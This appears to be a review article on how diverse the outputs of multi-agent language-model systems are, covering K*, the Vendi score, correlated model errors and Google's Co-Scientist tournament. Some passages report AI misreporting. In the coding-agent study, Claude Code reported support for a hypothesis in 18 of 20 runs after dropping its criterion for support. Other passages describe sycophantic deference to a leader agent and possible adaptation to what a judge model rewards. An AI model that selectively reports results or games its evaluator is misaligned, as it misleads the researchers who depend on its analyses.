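3. The eigenvalues λ of this table show how the reasoning is spread over independent directions. They also sum to 1.
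4. K* is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ is the entropy of the eigenvalues.

For two agents whose texts have similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. K* is 1 if the texts are identical, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.22 if their similarity is 0.9.

K* can rise when outputs differ in how they are written but not in the evidence behind them. In votes on ARC, adding personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models raised K* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy more, to 83.8%. With both personas and different models, K* was 1.52 and accuracy was 87.5%.

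Yang and colleagues used the answer key to calculate K* separately for agents that were right and agents that were wrong, to see which diversity helped. Team size and setup alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy between experiments. Adding K* for all agents raised this to 21%, and adding correct agents' K* instead raised it to 39%. Adding wrong agents' K* as well made almost no difference. The proposed explanation is that a right answer has firmer support when agents reach it by different routes, since a flaw in one route doesn't invalidate the others. Different routes to a wrong answer offer no such benefit, and if they lead to the same wrong answer, they give it more votes.

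Part of this result follows from how K* is calculated. K* can't exceed the number of texts it is calculated from, so a team with more correct agents can reach a higher K* among them, even if diversity didn't help them get the answer right. The analysis doesn't show that making correct reasoning more varied would raise accuracy. A designer also can't select for varied correct reasoning in advance, because telling correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning requires the answers.

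### What the theory proves

Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why adding more identical agents stops helping. They measure evidence as the number of bits by which the agents' outputs reduce uncertainty about the right answer. A question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits of uncertainty, so no team can supply more than 2 bits of evidence about it.

For agents that work in parallel, a second bound limits the total evidence to the sum of what each call would supply alone. Yang and colleagues write that their bounds do not depend on the number of calls, but this sum grows with every call. If each call would supply 0.5 bits alone, the bound is 1 bit for two different agents. For sixteen copies the sum is 8 bits, so the 2-bit limit applies instead. The bound is therefore higher for the sixteen copies, and it isn't enough to prove that copies saturate early.

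A third result does imply diminishing returns. It assumes that each channel has the same chance α of revealing any missing piece of evidence, independently of the other channels. After K channels, the expected share of uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − α) to the power K. With α = 0.3, this bound is 70% after one channel, 49% after two and 34% after three. But the theorem takes the number of channels as given, so the claim that identical agents provide few channels rests on the experiments.

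A team of copies can also keep improving as it grows if its members find different information. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents running one Qwen model searched the web to answer difficult questions and shared findings through a common hub. The average agent stopped improving once the team reached about five agents, but the combined answer kept improving up to eight, the largest team tested. Each agent followed its own path through the web, so the copies had different contexts. Different instructions alone may help less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports no benefit from assigning different strategies to copies of a model on competition mathematics problems.

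### Whether different models are independent

Different companies train their models separately, but often on similar data and with similar methods. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Answers from different models to the same request had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests.

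That contrast overstates the effect, because two answers to one request share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Still, the original study's pairs passed a threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. (A similarity of 0.7 would also give two agents a K* of only about 1.5, although Yang and colleagues used another embedding model.)

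Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models by content and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, while the rest were spread across many rarer images. People might favour the river as heavily, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither study has a human comparison. Even so, a team that adds a second model to get new ideas will often get the river again. Asking for something less obvious helped somewhat. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

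In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. This suggests that teams of strong models may gain less from mixing different models than the small models Yang and colleagues studied.

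Newer tests on larger models mostly support this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to about 2.6 at most. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

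In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The overlap was more extreme in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), where Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls. The correlation between their correctness was 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Testing on markets probably exaggerates the problem, because an unforeseeable event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

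Some combinations do help. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, averaged probability forecasts on 113 questions about world events. The formula fits averaged forecasts better than it fits votes. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. The best team of five forecasts had two from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy, but replacing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100, while replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The team was chosen and scored on the same questions, so the same mix may not be the best on new ones.

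### Diversity and the quality of the members

Mixing models can also bring in weaker ones. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which a model combines several answers into one. Systems that combined repeated answers from the single best model outperformed those that combined answers from different models by 6.6% on a test of instruction-following, and by an average of 3.8% across several other benchmarks.

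Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest member got wrong. But a majority vote beat the strongest member in only 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 5% on TruthfulQA and 0.6% on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. When two members outvoted the strongest, they were about three to four times as likely to overturn a right answer as to correct a wrong one. One common diversity score, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, rose almost exactly in line with the members' average error rate, so a designer who picked teams by that score would mostly pick weak models.

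Most trios drawn at random contain models of unequal strength, so these figures don't rule out gains from well-matched teams. The comparison is also demanding, because a designer may not know in advance which model is strongest. When Kim chose the strongest member on half the questions and tested it on the other half, the trios won somewhat more often, in 16%, 13% and 3% of cases. Yang and colleagues' baseline, the average of three models, is much easier to beat.

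### Twenty analyses by each of two coding agents

Data can be analyzed in many defensible ways, so agents can use different methods even when they reach similar answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) twenty times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. All had the same data. Each run planned its analysis, wrote the code and drew a conclusion, with no memory of the other runs.

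The agents did not settle on one standard method. Codex fitted about as many statistical models per run as a human team, and Claude Code fitted nearly three times as many. Alizadeh and colleagues compared these models on 174 choices, such as which countries to include. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of choices present in both, divided by the number present in either.

| Pair of statistical models | Median overlap |
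|---|---|
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |

The two agents' analyses resembled each other more than either agent's resembled those of the human teams. A Claude Code analysis had more in common with a typical Codex analysis than with another Claude Code analysis. By this measure, adding a second Claude Code analysis to the first would give more variety than adding one from Codex, and adding one from a human team would give the most.

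A varied set of analyses also gives whoever writes the conclusion more to choose from. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it now reported support in 18 of 20 runs, usually after omitting from its plan any rule for what would count as support. Codex reported support in 5.

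## Ten thousand research proposals written by groups of agents

The Claude Code and Codex runs had no contact with one another, but *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that talk before they write. The researchers collected more than 10,000 research proposals from groups of agents. They varied the agents' roles, the size of the group and what each agent could read, and measured how much the proposals differed from one another.

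Each group worked on one of 20 machine learning topics, such as reinforcement learning or causal reasoning. Most groups had three agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. The agents talked for four rounds, and then one of them wrote a single proposal with a problem, a hypothesis, a method and an experiment plan. That agent had to build on specific points from the discussion. Chen and colleagues ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting, so each setting produced about 1,000 proposals. Agents in one session could not see what agents in another had written.

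### The Vendi score

Chen and colleagues measure diversity mainly with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023. The score can be read as the effective number of different proposals in a set. It is the same calculation as Yang and colleagues' K*, applied here to finished proposals.

In an example with four proposals for the flooded street, two recommend the pond in identical words and two recommend wider drains in identical words. The two ideas have a similarity of 0, so the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is 1 bit, which gives a score of 2. The table lists the scores for some sets of fifty proposals.

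| Fifty proposals | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| All identical | 1.0 |
| 45 copies of one idea, 5 of an unrelated one | 1.4 |
| 25 copies each of two unrelated ideas | 2.0 |
| All different, but every pair has a similarity of 0.8 | 3.5 |
| All completely unrelated | 50.0 |

The fourth row is the closest to real proposals on a shared topic. One of Chen and colleagues' settings scored 3.09 within a topic, with an average similarity of about 0.82 between proposals. Three unrelated ideas, each repeated word for word, would also score about 3, but their average similarity would be only about 0.33. The score is therefore better for comparing settings than for counting ideas, and a score of 3.09 doesn't mean that fifty sessions came up with three ideas.

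Chen and colleagues checked the Vendi score against human judgment by asking five PhD students in AI to pick the more diverse set from pairs of proposal sets. The students did not know which system had written each set. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases, and the average distance between proposals matched it in 81%. Guessing would match it in 50%.

### Students, experts and leaders

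Chen and colleagues gave the agents five different sets of roles. The table shows the Vendi score over all 20 topics pooled, the average score within a single topic, and ratings out of 10 for a sample of 60 proposals per setting. The within-topic score for the mixed-rank group is derived from a difference that the paper reports.

| Group | Vendi, all topics | Vendi, within a topic | Quality | Novelty | Workability |
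|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| A senior, a mid-career and a junior researcher | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three researchers with no distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

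Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity. They emphasise the gap between the students' score of 8.08 and the interdisciplinary experts' 4.65. But these scores pool all 20 topics, and a system that wrote the same proposal fifty times for each topic could still score up to 20 if the topics were unrelated. The pooled score therefore depends heavily on how much proposals differ between topics. The interdisciplinary groups always contained a biologist and a medical researcher, even when the topic was reinforcement learning, and "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their titles. Much of their low score probably comes from this tendency to bring medicine into every topic, which has little to do with authority. The groups with a leader, where authority is most explicit, had the second-highest pooled score.

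The within-topic scores support the claim about leaders better. Groups with a leader scored 2.29, against 3.09 for groups of three researchers without distinct roles. The gap persisted when Chen and colleagues raised or lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. In the transcripts, collaborators tended to follow the leader, which may explain the gap. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned brain imaging to one collaborator and its limitations and ethics to the other, and the final proposal was about brain imaging. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on..." in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, but the collaborators' prompt told them to follow the leader's assignments, so they may have been doing as instructed.

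Another comparison in the paper implies a score of 1.66 rather than 3.09 for the same kind of group. Using the lower figure would move these groups from the most diverse of the five within a topic to the least. The higher figure seems more reliable because it recurs in several experiments, while 1.66 matches the score of a GPT-5.1 group elsewhere in the paper and may be a mix-up.

A further experiment separated seniority from hierarchy. None of the groups had a leader, but some agents had the role of a senior researcher and others that of a junior one. The senior groups averaged 3.02 and the junior groups 2.89, a small but statistically significant difference. Whether the prompts gave specific directions or invited free exploration made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces diversity only in combination with a hierarchy.

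The student groups produced the most diverse set of proposals, but their proposals were rated the least novel, though also the most workable. Chen and colleagues call the quality differences modest because they span only 0.62 points out of 10. However, the ratings cluster so tightly around 8 that the gap between the students and the interdisciplinary experts is about one and a half standard deviations. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and rated the proposals, and the human check covered only diversity.

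Chen and colleagues also tried groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Mixing models raised the interdisciplinary groups' within-topic score from 2.20 to 2.94. It did not raise the student groups' score in a trial on five topics, but in a larger trial on all 20 topics their score rose from 2.76 to 3.40. The larger trial is more reliable, and it suggests that mixing models can add variety with or without a hierarchy.

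### Seven agents and one proposal

When Chen and colleagues increased the group from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. They call this an efficiency gap, in which each new agent overlaps more with the others.

The total score rose only slightly, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Dividing these totals by the number of agents gives the two figures above. If the total had stayed at 3.09, the score per agent would still have fallen to 0.44, so nearly all of the fall comes from dividing by more agents.

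The division is also hard to interpret. Each session produces one proposal however many agents take part, and the score compares the proposals from fifty separate sessions. There is no obvious reason to expect those fifty proposals to be more than twice as varied when seven agents discuss each one instead of three. Adding four agents per session increased variety by only about 7%, though the increase was fairly consistent, occurring in 17 of the 20 topics.

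### Variety within a session and between sessions

The low diversity that Chen and colleagues report means that sessions resembled one another. Within a session, the group's general direction settled over the rounds, but its contributions spread more widely around that direction.

Teams of agents can each discuss a problem in growing detail and still all reach the same recommendation. Suppose fifty towns each ask a team about a flooded street. Every team might discuss more and more details of drainage, including pipe widths, gratings and maintenance, and still recommend wider drains. Each town would see a lively discussion, and only someone who compared the towns would notice the repetition.

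The study is less direct evidence on whether reading makes agents' proposals more alike. The agents in a session don't each submit a final proposal, so their proposals from before and after the discussion can't be compared. The main experiments also compare groups with one another, which shows the effect of roles and rules more clearly than the effect of talking.

### Writing before talking

One of the rules that Chen and colleagues tested comes from research on human brainstorming. Experiments found that people produce more ideas alone than in a group, contrary to the idea that the advertising executive Alex Osborn had popularised in the mid-twentieth century. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) identified a main cause, which they called production blocking, where people can't easily come up with ideas while they listen to others. The nominal group technique, a method for running meetings, avoids this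 problem by having people write down ideas alone before they discuss them.

A person waiting for a turn may forget an idea or stop looking for new ones. Language model agents don't have quite this problem, because they do nothing between turns and have no half-formed idea to lose. For them, blind writing mainly prevents the anchoring that comes from speaking in turn.

Chen and colleagues had agents write the first round without seeing each other's work and then hold a discussion. This gave the highest diversity at the start of a session, but the within-topic Vendi scores show that it did not do so in the final proposals. In the "full history" condition, the agents spoke in turn and could read everything said so far. The paper describes only loosely how "standard" discussion differed from this.

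| Groups | Standard discussion | Full history | Blind writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, PhD students | 2.76 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary experts | 1.66 | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Blind writing scored higher on diversity than standard discussion only with GPT-5.1, and it never scored higher than discussion with the full history. For the senior researchers, it scored lower than discussion with the full history on all 20 topics. These figures do not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that blind writing "consistently" yields higher diversity.

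A possible explanation is that blind writing adds variety within a session but removes it between sessions. In the earlier example, each agent would propose drains with probability 0.6, kerbs with 0.3 and the pond with 0.1. If everyone in a session follows the first speaker, the session recommends the pond 10% of the time. If three agents instead write blind and the group adopts the majority's idea, or a random one if all three differ, the session starts with more ideas but recommends drains 68% of the time, kerbs 25% and the pond only 6%. Over many sessions, the Vendi score of the recommendations falls from 2.45 to 2.19 (if the three ideas count as unrelated). Chen and colleagues' agents did not vote, but any discussion that favours the most common opening idea would have a similar effect.

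Their other remedy was to split the group into random subgroups in each round, so agents could read only what their own subgroups had written. This kept more criticism going in the later rounds, according to a model that rated how far each speaker challenged the previous one.

### One call against sixteen agents

Comparing groups with each other can't show whether several agents are needed at all. Studies that compare a team with a single agent usually give the team's agents different roles or viewpoints and the single agent a plain prompt, so the team's extra variety may come from the prompts. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by giving both sides the same viewpoints.

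They used 300 open-ended questions modelled on psychological tests of creativity, such as what to do with a brick or what would change if nobody could lie. For each question, a model first listed up to 16 viewpoints, for example ethical, psychological and political. It then wrote a one-sentence answer from each viewpoint in one of three ways:

- One call received all the viewpoints and wrote all the answers as a list.
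- Separate calls wrote one answer each, in sequence, and each call could read the earlier answers.
- Separate agents wrote one answer each, in parallel, without seeing the others.

With 16 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, the Vendi score was 6.67 for the single call, 4.75 for the sequence and 4.20 for the parallel agents. The order was the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B. Cui and colleagues also tried intermediate arrangements, and diversity fell steadily as they divided the 16 answers among more agents.

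| GPT-4.1-mini agents | Answers from each | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.01 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.35 |
| 16 | 1 | 4.20 |

Cui and colleagues' main explanation is that isolated agents can't tell when they are repeating each other. The next round supports this. Each parallel agent read all 16 earlier answers and was told to avoid repeating them, which made the new answers more varied, with a score of 5.10. But the sequential calls could also read earlier answers, and they still scored well below the single call. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that a model asked for a list may follow a habit of human writing, in which each item is supposed to add something new.

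For 16 answers, the parallel agents also cost about 8.5 times as much as the single call, and the sequence about 12 times as much, mostly because every call processes the question and the earlier answers again. The extra variety did not seem to come from nonsense. GPT-4o checked about 210,000 answers from the single call and the parallel agents and flagged only 74 for logical errors, four-fifths of them from the parallel agents.

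Writing one-sentence answers is much easier than writing research proposals, so a single call that had to write 16 full proposals might do worse. Still, the experiment suggests another possible explanation for some of the repetition between Chen and colleagues' fifty sessions. The sessions were isolated from one another, like the parallel agents, so some of the repetition may have come from that isolation rather than from the discussions. A simple test would be to give each new session the titles of all earlier proposals and ask it for something different.

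Chen and colleagues also told their agents to build on what others had said, while Cui and colleagues told theirs to avoid it. Whether conditioning reduces diversity seems to depend heavily on what the agents are told to do with the text they read.

### Agents that choose their own reading

Agents can also become more varied by reading different sources. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with single agents. A model either received a fixed list of papers about a scientific subfield or looked for papers itself, with up to ten searches or look-ups, and then proposed one hypothesis. The study collected three hypotheses per model, subfield and condition, for 33 models and 40 subfields.

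The average Vendi score of the three hypotheses rose from 1.94 with the fixed list to 2.09 with searching, out of a maximum of 3. The increase was small but very consistent, and it tended to be larger for models whose hypotheses had been less varied with the fixed list. The agents' searches found newer and less cited papers, with a median of 16 citations against 2,207 for those on the fixed lists, which may be why their ideas varied more.

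More variety did not bring more originality. Three judge models compared each hypothesis with earlier papers and rated originality slightly lower when the agents had searched, though the difference was not significant. Feasibility scores rose by 1.2 points out of 10. The agents worked separately, so these results don't show what a group would do with the material its members had each read. They are consistent with the earlier finding that copies of one model kept adding useful information when each searched the web independently.

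### When two ideas count as the same

All of these scores depend on a measure of similarity between texts, and the choice of embedding model changes them considerably. When Chen and colleagues switched to another model, the student groups' pooled score fell from 8.08 to 5.85, although the students still ranked first and the interdisciplinary experts last. An unsuitable measure can hide a difference almost completely. In Mo and colleagues' comparison, the fixed reading lists had almost no papers in common with those the agents found, but the average embeddings of the two sets had a similarity of 0.87.

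In October 2026, Byun, Wang and colleagues tested such judgments directly in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, using a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. Each explanation is a chain of causes, from an initiating event to the observed result. They made controlled edits to the explanations and checked whether word overlap, embedding similarity and a judge model with written criteria would treat the original and edited versions as the same idea.

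All three methods correctly ignored changes in wording. Their results differed when the edit replaced the initiating event but kept the rest of the chain. For example, one explanation of liver damage might start with a drug that blocks a transport protein and another with a toxic breakdown product, with identical later steps. A biologist would test the two in different ways. The table shows how often each method classified such pairs as different.

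| Method | Pairs called different |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0% |
| Embedding similarity | 8% |
| Judge model, no criteria | 38% |
| Judge model, written criteria | 83% |
| Judge model, criteria applied step by step | 96% |

The same pairs can therefore look almost entirely alike or almost entirely different, and changing only the wording of the judge's instructions moves the figure from 38% to 96%. None of these figures is simply the right one. Byun and colleagues decided in advance to count an explanation as new if it had a new initiating event, and the better-instructed judges applied that definition more often. When an edit replaced a step in the middle of the chain, even the judge with written criteria called only 13% of the pairs different. The audit covers four confidential cases, and nobody knows which explanations were true.

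The audit suggests that the embeddings in Chen and colleagues' study may fail to distinguish proposals that differ only in one decisive step, such as the central hypothesis. The Vendi score has no cut-off between "same" and "different", but it relies on the same kind of similarity. If some groups tend to vary the central hypothesis and others the vocabulary, the score would favour the groups that vary the vocabulary. The agreement with the PhD students is somewhat reassuring, but they compared whole sets of proposals and didn't decide which individual ideas were the same.

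Byun and colleagues also found a case in which interaction between agents made separate runs less alike. They started repeated runs from the same five hypotheses, and without criticism every run ended with the same explanations. After one round in which a critic agent challenged the hypotheses and a proposer agent revised them, 58% to 76% of the matched explanations differed between runs. Five rounds of criticism produced almost no more difference than one. The fixed starting point left the runs without criticism little room to differ, so the result is not a fair comparison with Chen and colleagues' groups. It is unknown whether the revised explanations were better.

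### When low diversity is appropriate

When a question has one right answer, most of the answers in a varied set are wrong. Chen and colleagues found low diversity on physics and policy tasks, and they warn that forcing more could lead models to make things up. This is convincing for physics but less so for policy, where the models may agree because they share the same habits. A council dealing with a flooded street, for example, would want to hear about other options, such as a pond. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with roles and group structure on these tasks, so the effects they found may not carry over.

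Low diversity between sessions also matters little to someone who will run the system only once and see a single proposal. Going by DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the best choice for that person would be the interdisciplinary experts, who scored highest for quality and novelty. The student groups become more attractive to someone who can collect many proposals and has a good way to choose among them, such as expert reviewers or a tournament.

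## Google's Co-Scientist and the ranking of hypotheses by tournament

Google's Co-Scientist runs such a tournament on research hypotheses. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with an overview of promising directions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe its design and tests in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. In most of the experiments, every agent ran a Gemini 2.0 model, so the differences between agents came from their instructions and tools.

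### One research goal from start to finish

The paper's running example concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. (Gottweis and colleagues caution that the example may contain errors.) A scientist asks for a new hypothesis about what drives the disease. A supervisor agent turns the request into a plan and puts the first task in a queue. The published pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English, then runs as follows:

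1. The generation agent searches the literature or simulates a debate among experts, and writes hypotheses. One of them is that stress chemically alters two proteins in the pores of the cell nucleus. A third protein, TDP-43, then gets stuck there and disrupts traffic in and out of the nucleus.
2. The reflection agent reviews each new hypothesis with the help of web searches and breaks it down into assumptions. Here it objects that the hypothesis doesn't explain why motor neurons in particular would suffer.
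3. The reviewed hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. The ranking agent simulates a debate about two hypotheses at a time and declares one of them better.
4. When the queue is empty, the system runs more matches. If the hypotheses have stopped improving, the evolution agent takes the top five and writes new ones by combining them, simplifying them or drawing analogies.
5. From time to time, the meta-review agent summarises the most common criticisms from all the reviews and debates. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions.

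A proximity agent also maps which hypotheses resemble each other. The loop ends when the system reaches a limit on the number of hypotheses or matches per hypothesis. The meta-review agent then turns the ten top-ranked hypotheses into an overview. In its overview for ALS, the agent proposed work on the cell's energy supply, RNA processing, and protein quality and transport through the nuclear pores.

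The paper reproduces part of one ALS match, which compared the nuclear pore hypothesis with a rival hypothesis that the cell's own stress response triggers the disease. The simulated experts found the rival more original but "high-risk, high-reward", and chose the pore hypothesis because standard experiments could test it. The prompt for these debates tells the model to choose as if "only one can be implemented", which favours safe ideas. A laboratory that can test five hypotheses might well want to include a risky one, but no single match compares possible sets of five.

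### Elo ratings

The rating system comes from chess, where Arpad Elo devised it. It predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. If a hypothesis has rating A and its opponent has rating B, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1200 that meets one rated 1400 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, so it should win about 24% of such matches. After the match, the hypothesis's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The pseudocode doesn't give the update constant K. With an illustrative value of 32, a win adds 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and a loss subtracts about 8. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

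Every hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200, and the winner of each match gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average stays at 1200 whether the hypotheses are good or bad. A rating reflects only how often the judge preferred a hypothesis to its rivals, so even a tournament of worthless hypotheses would produce a leader with a high rating.

### How the tournament shapes later proposals

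The first hypotheses can be fairly independent of each other, but later ones depend heavily on the system's earlier output, because the evolution agent receives the hypotheses that won in the tournament, the generation agent receives existing hypotheses, and all the agents receive the summary of criticisms.

Some parts of the system should increase variety. The generation agent reviews the existing hypotheses to find unexplored areas, and one prompt instructs the evolution agent to produce an "out-of-the-box" idea that borrows from the others only by analogy. Recombining the winners should reduce variety. If the system were given the council's flood problem and the judge favoured drainage, the top five hypotheses might all be versions of wider drains, and most of the next generation would be derived from them. The pond proposal would remain available, because the evolution agent adds hypotheses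 and never replaces any, but it would contribute to new ones only if it won enough matches to reach the top.

The proximity agent offers some protection against this. The system is more likely to match similar hypotheses, which can keep them from crowding the top of the ranking. If ten versions of the drainage idea mostly play one another, the points that one version gains come from the other nine, so they can't all rise in the ranking together. The map also helps the system remove duplicates and lets the scientist browse hypotheses by group. In the pseudocode, however, the steps that pick five hypotheses for recombination and ten for the overview take the highest-ranked ones without using the map.

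Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the proximity agent as helping to ensure a diverse exploration of the research space. Gottweis and colleagues compared the agent's similarity scores with differences in quality, and found that hypotheses it scored as similar also tended to be of similar quality. This suggests that the scores carry some information, but not that the agent makes the final list more varied. They did not measure its effect on diversity, which would require comparing runs with and without the agent, using a diversity measure such as the Vendi score. They warn that systems like theirs could homogenise research directions.

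### Whether higher-rated hypotheses are better

The most direct test of the ratings used GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Co-Scientist treated each question as a research goal and produced many competing answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often on average, both across questions and among the answers to a single question. The top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings therefore help identify correct answers, at least when one of a few listed options is known to be correct, but open research questions have no such list.

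The reviews that feed into the tournament are less impressive. Gottweis and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher review score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. On GPQA the figure was 0.643 without web search and 0.651 with it. They also built a benchmark that required the system to rediscover the hypotheses of recent biology preprints. The figure there was 0.521, or 0.597 when the reviewer could use the meta-review agent's summary.

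Web search made far more difference to judgments of novelty. The reflection agent rated ideas that others had already published 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without search and 2.38 with it.

The benefit of evolving the winners is less certain. On the 134 GPQA questions where an evolved answer finished first, the best evolved answer was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best original answer. The margin of error for this difference runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11.

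For 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings than the earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as self-improvement with more computation. But the agents wrote the later hypotheses with the tournament's earlier criticisms in their instructions, so the ratings may have risen partly because the agents adapted to what the judge rates highly. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's own ratings eventually placed its hypotheses above those of other models and the experts' best guesses. Two of those models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, came close with much less computation.

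Human experts gave Co-Scientist a much narrower lead. On 11 of these goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had written which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but ranking at random would give 2.5. It also scored highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Four judge models ranked the same systems on all 15 goals, and all put Co-Scientist first. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

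In a larger exercise, nine cancer and blood specialists from one institution assessed 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer and mostly agreed that the proposals were strong. However, another expert had already removed proposals that seemed implausible, so the ratings reflect both the system's output and the human filtering.

### Laboratory tests and who chose them

Gottweis and colleagues tested some hypotheses in the laboratory. The leukaemia experiments used acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

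| Problem | Who chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | Oncologists chose 5 from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence in leukaemia | Experts chose 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited several types of leukaemia cell |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | Experts reviewed the system's proposals, and the team tested 7 | 5 of 7 worked better together in one cell line, 3 of 7 in another |
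| Targets for treating liver scarring | Experts chose 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs for 2 of 3 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| How certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species | Nobody needed to choose, because a laboratory already had an unpublished answer | The top-ranked hypothesis matched it |

In all but the last case, people made the final selection. Gottweis and colleagues drew up the first shortlist by ranking the drugs on both the system's review score and data from DepMap, a public database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive, rather than on the tournament alone. They kept only candidates that scored highly on both. One of the three successful drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited effect in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, but Co-Scientist proposed using it at an earlier stage of treatment.

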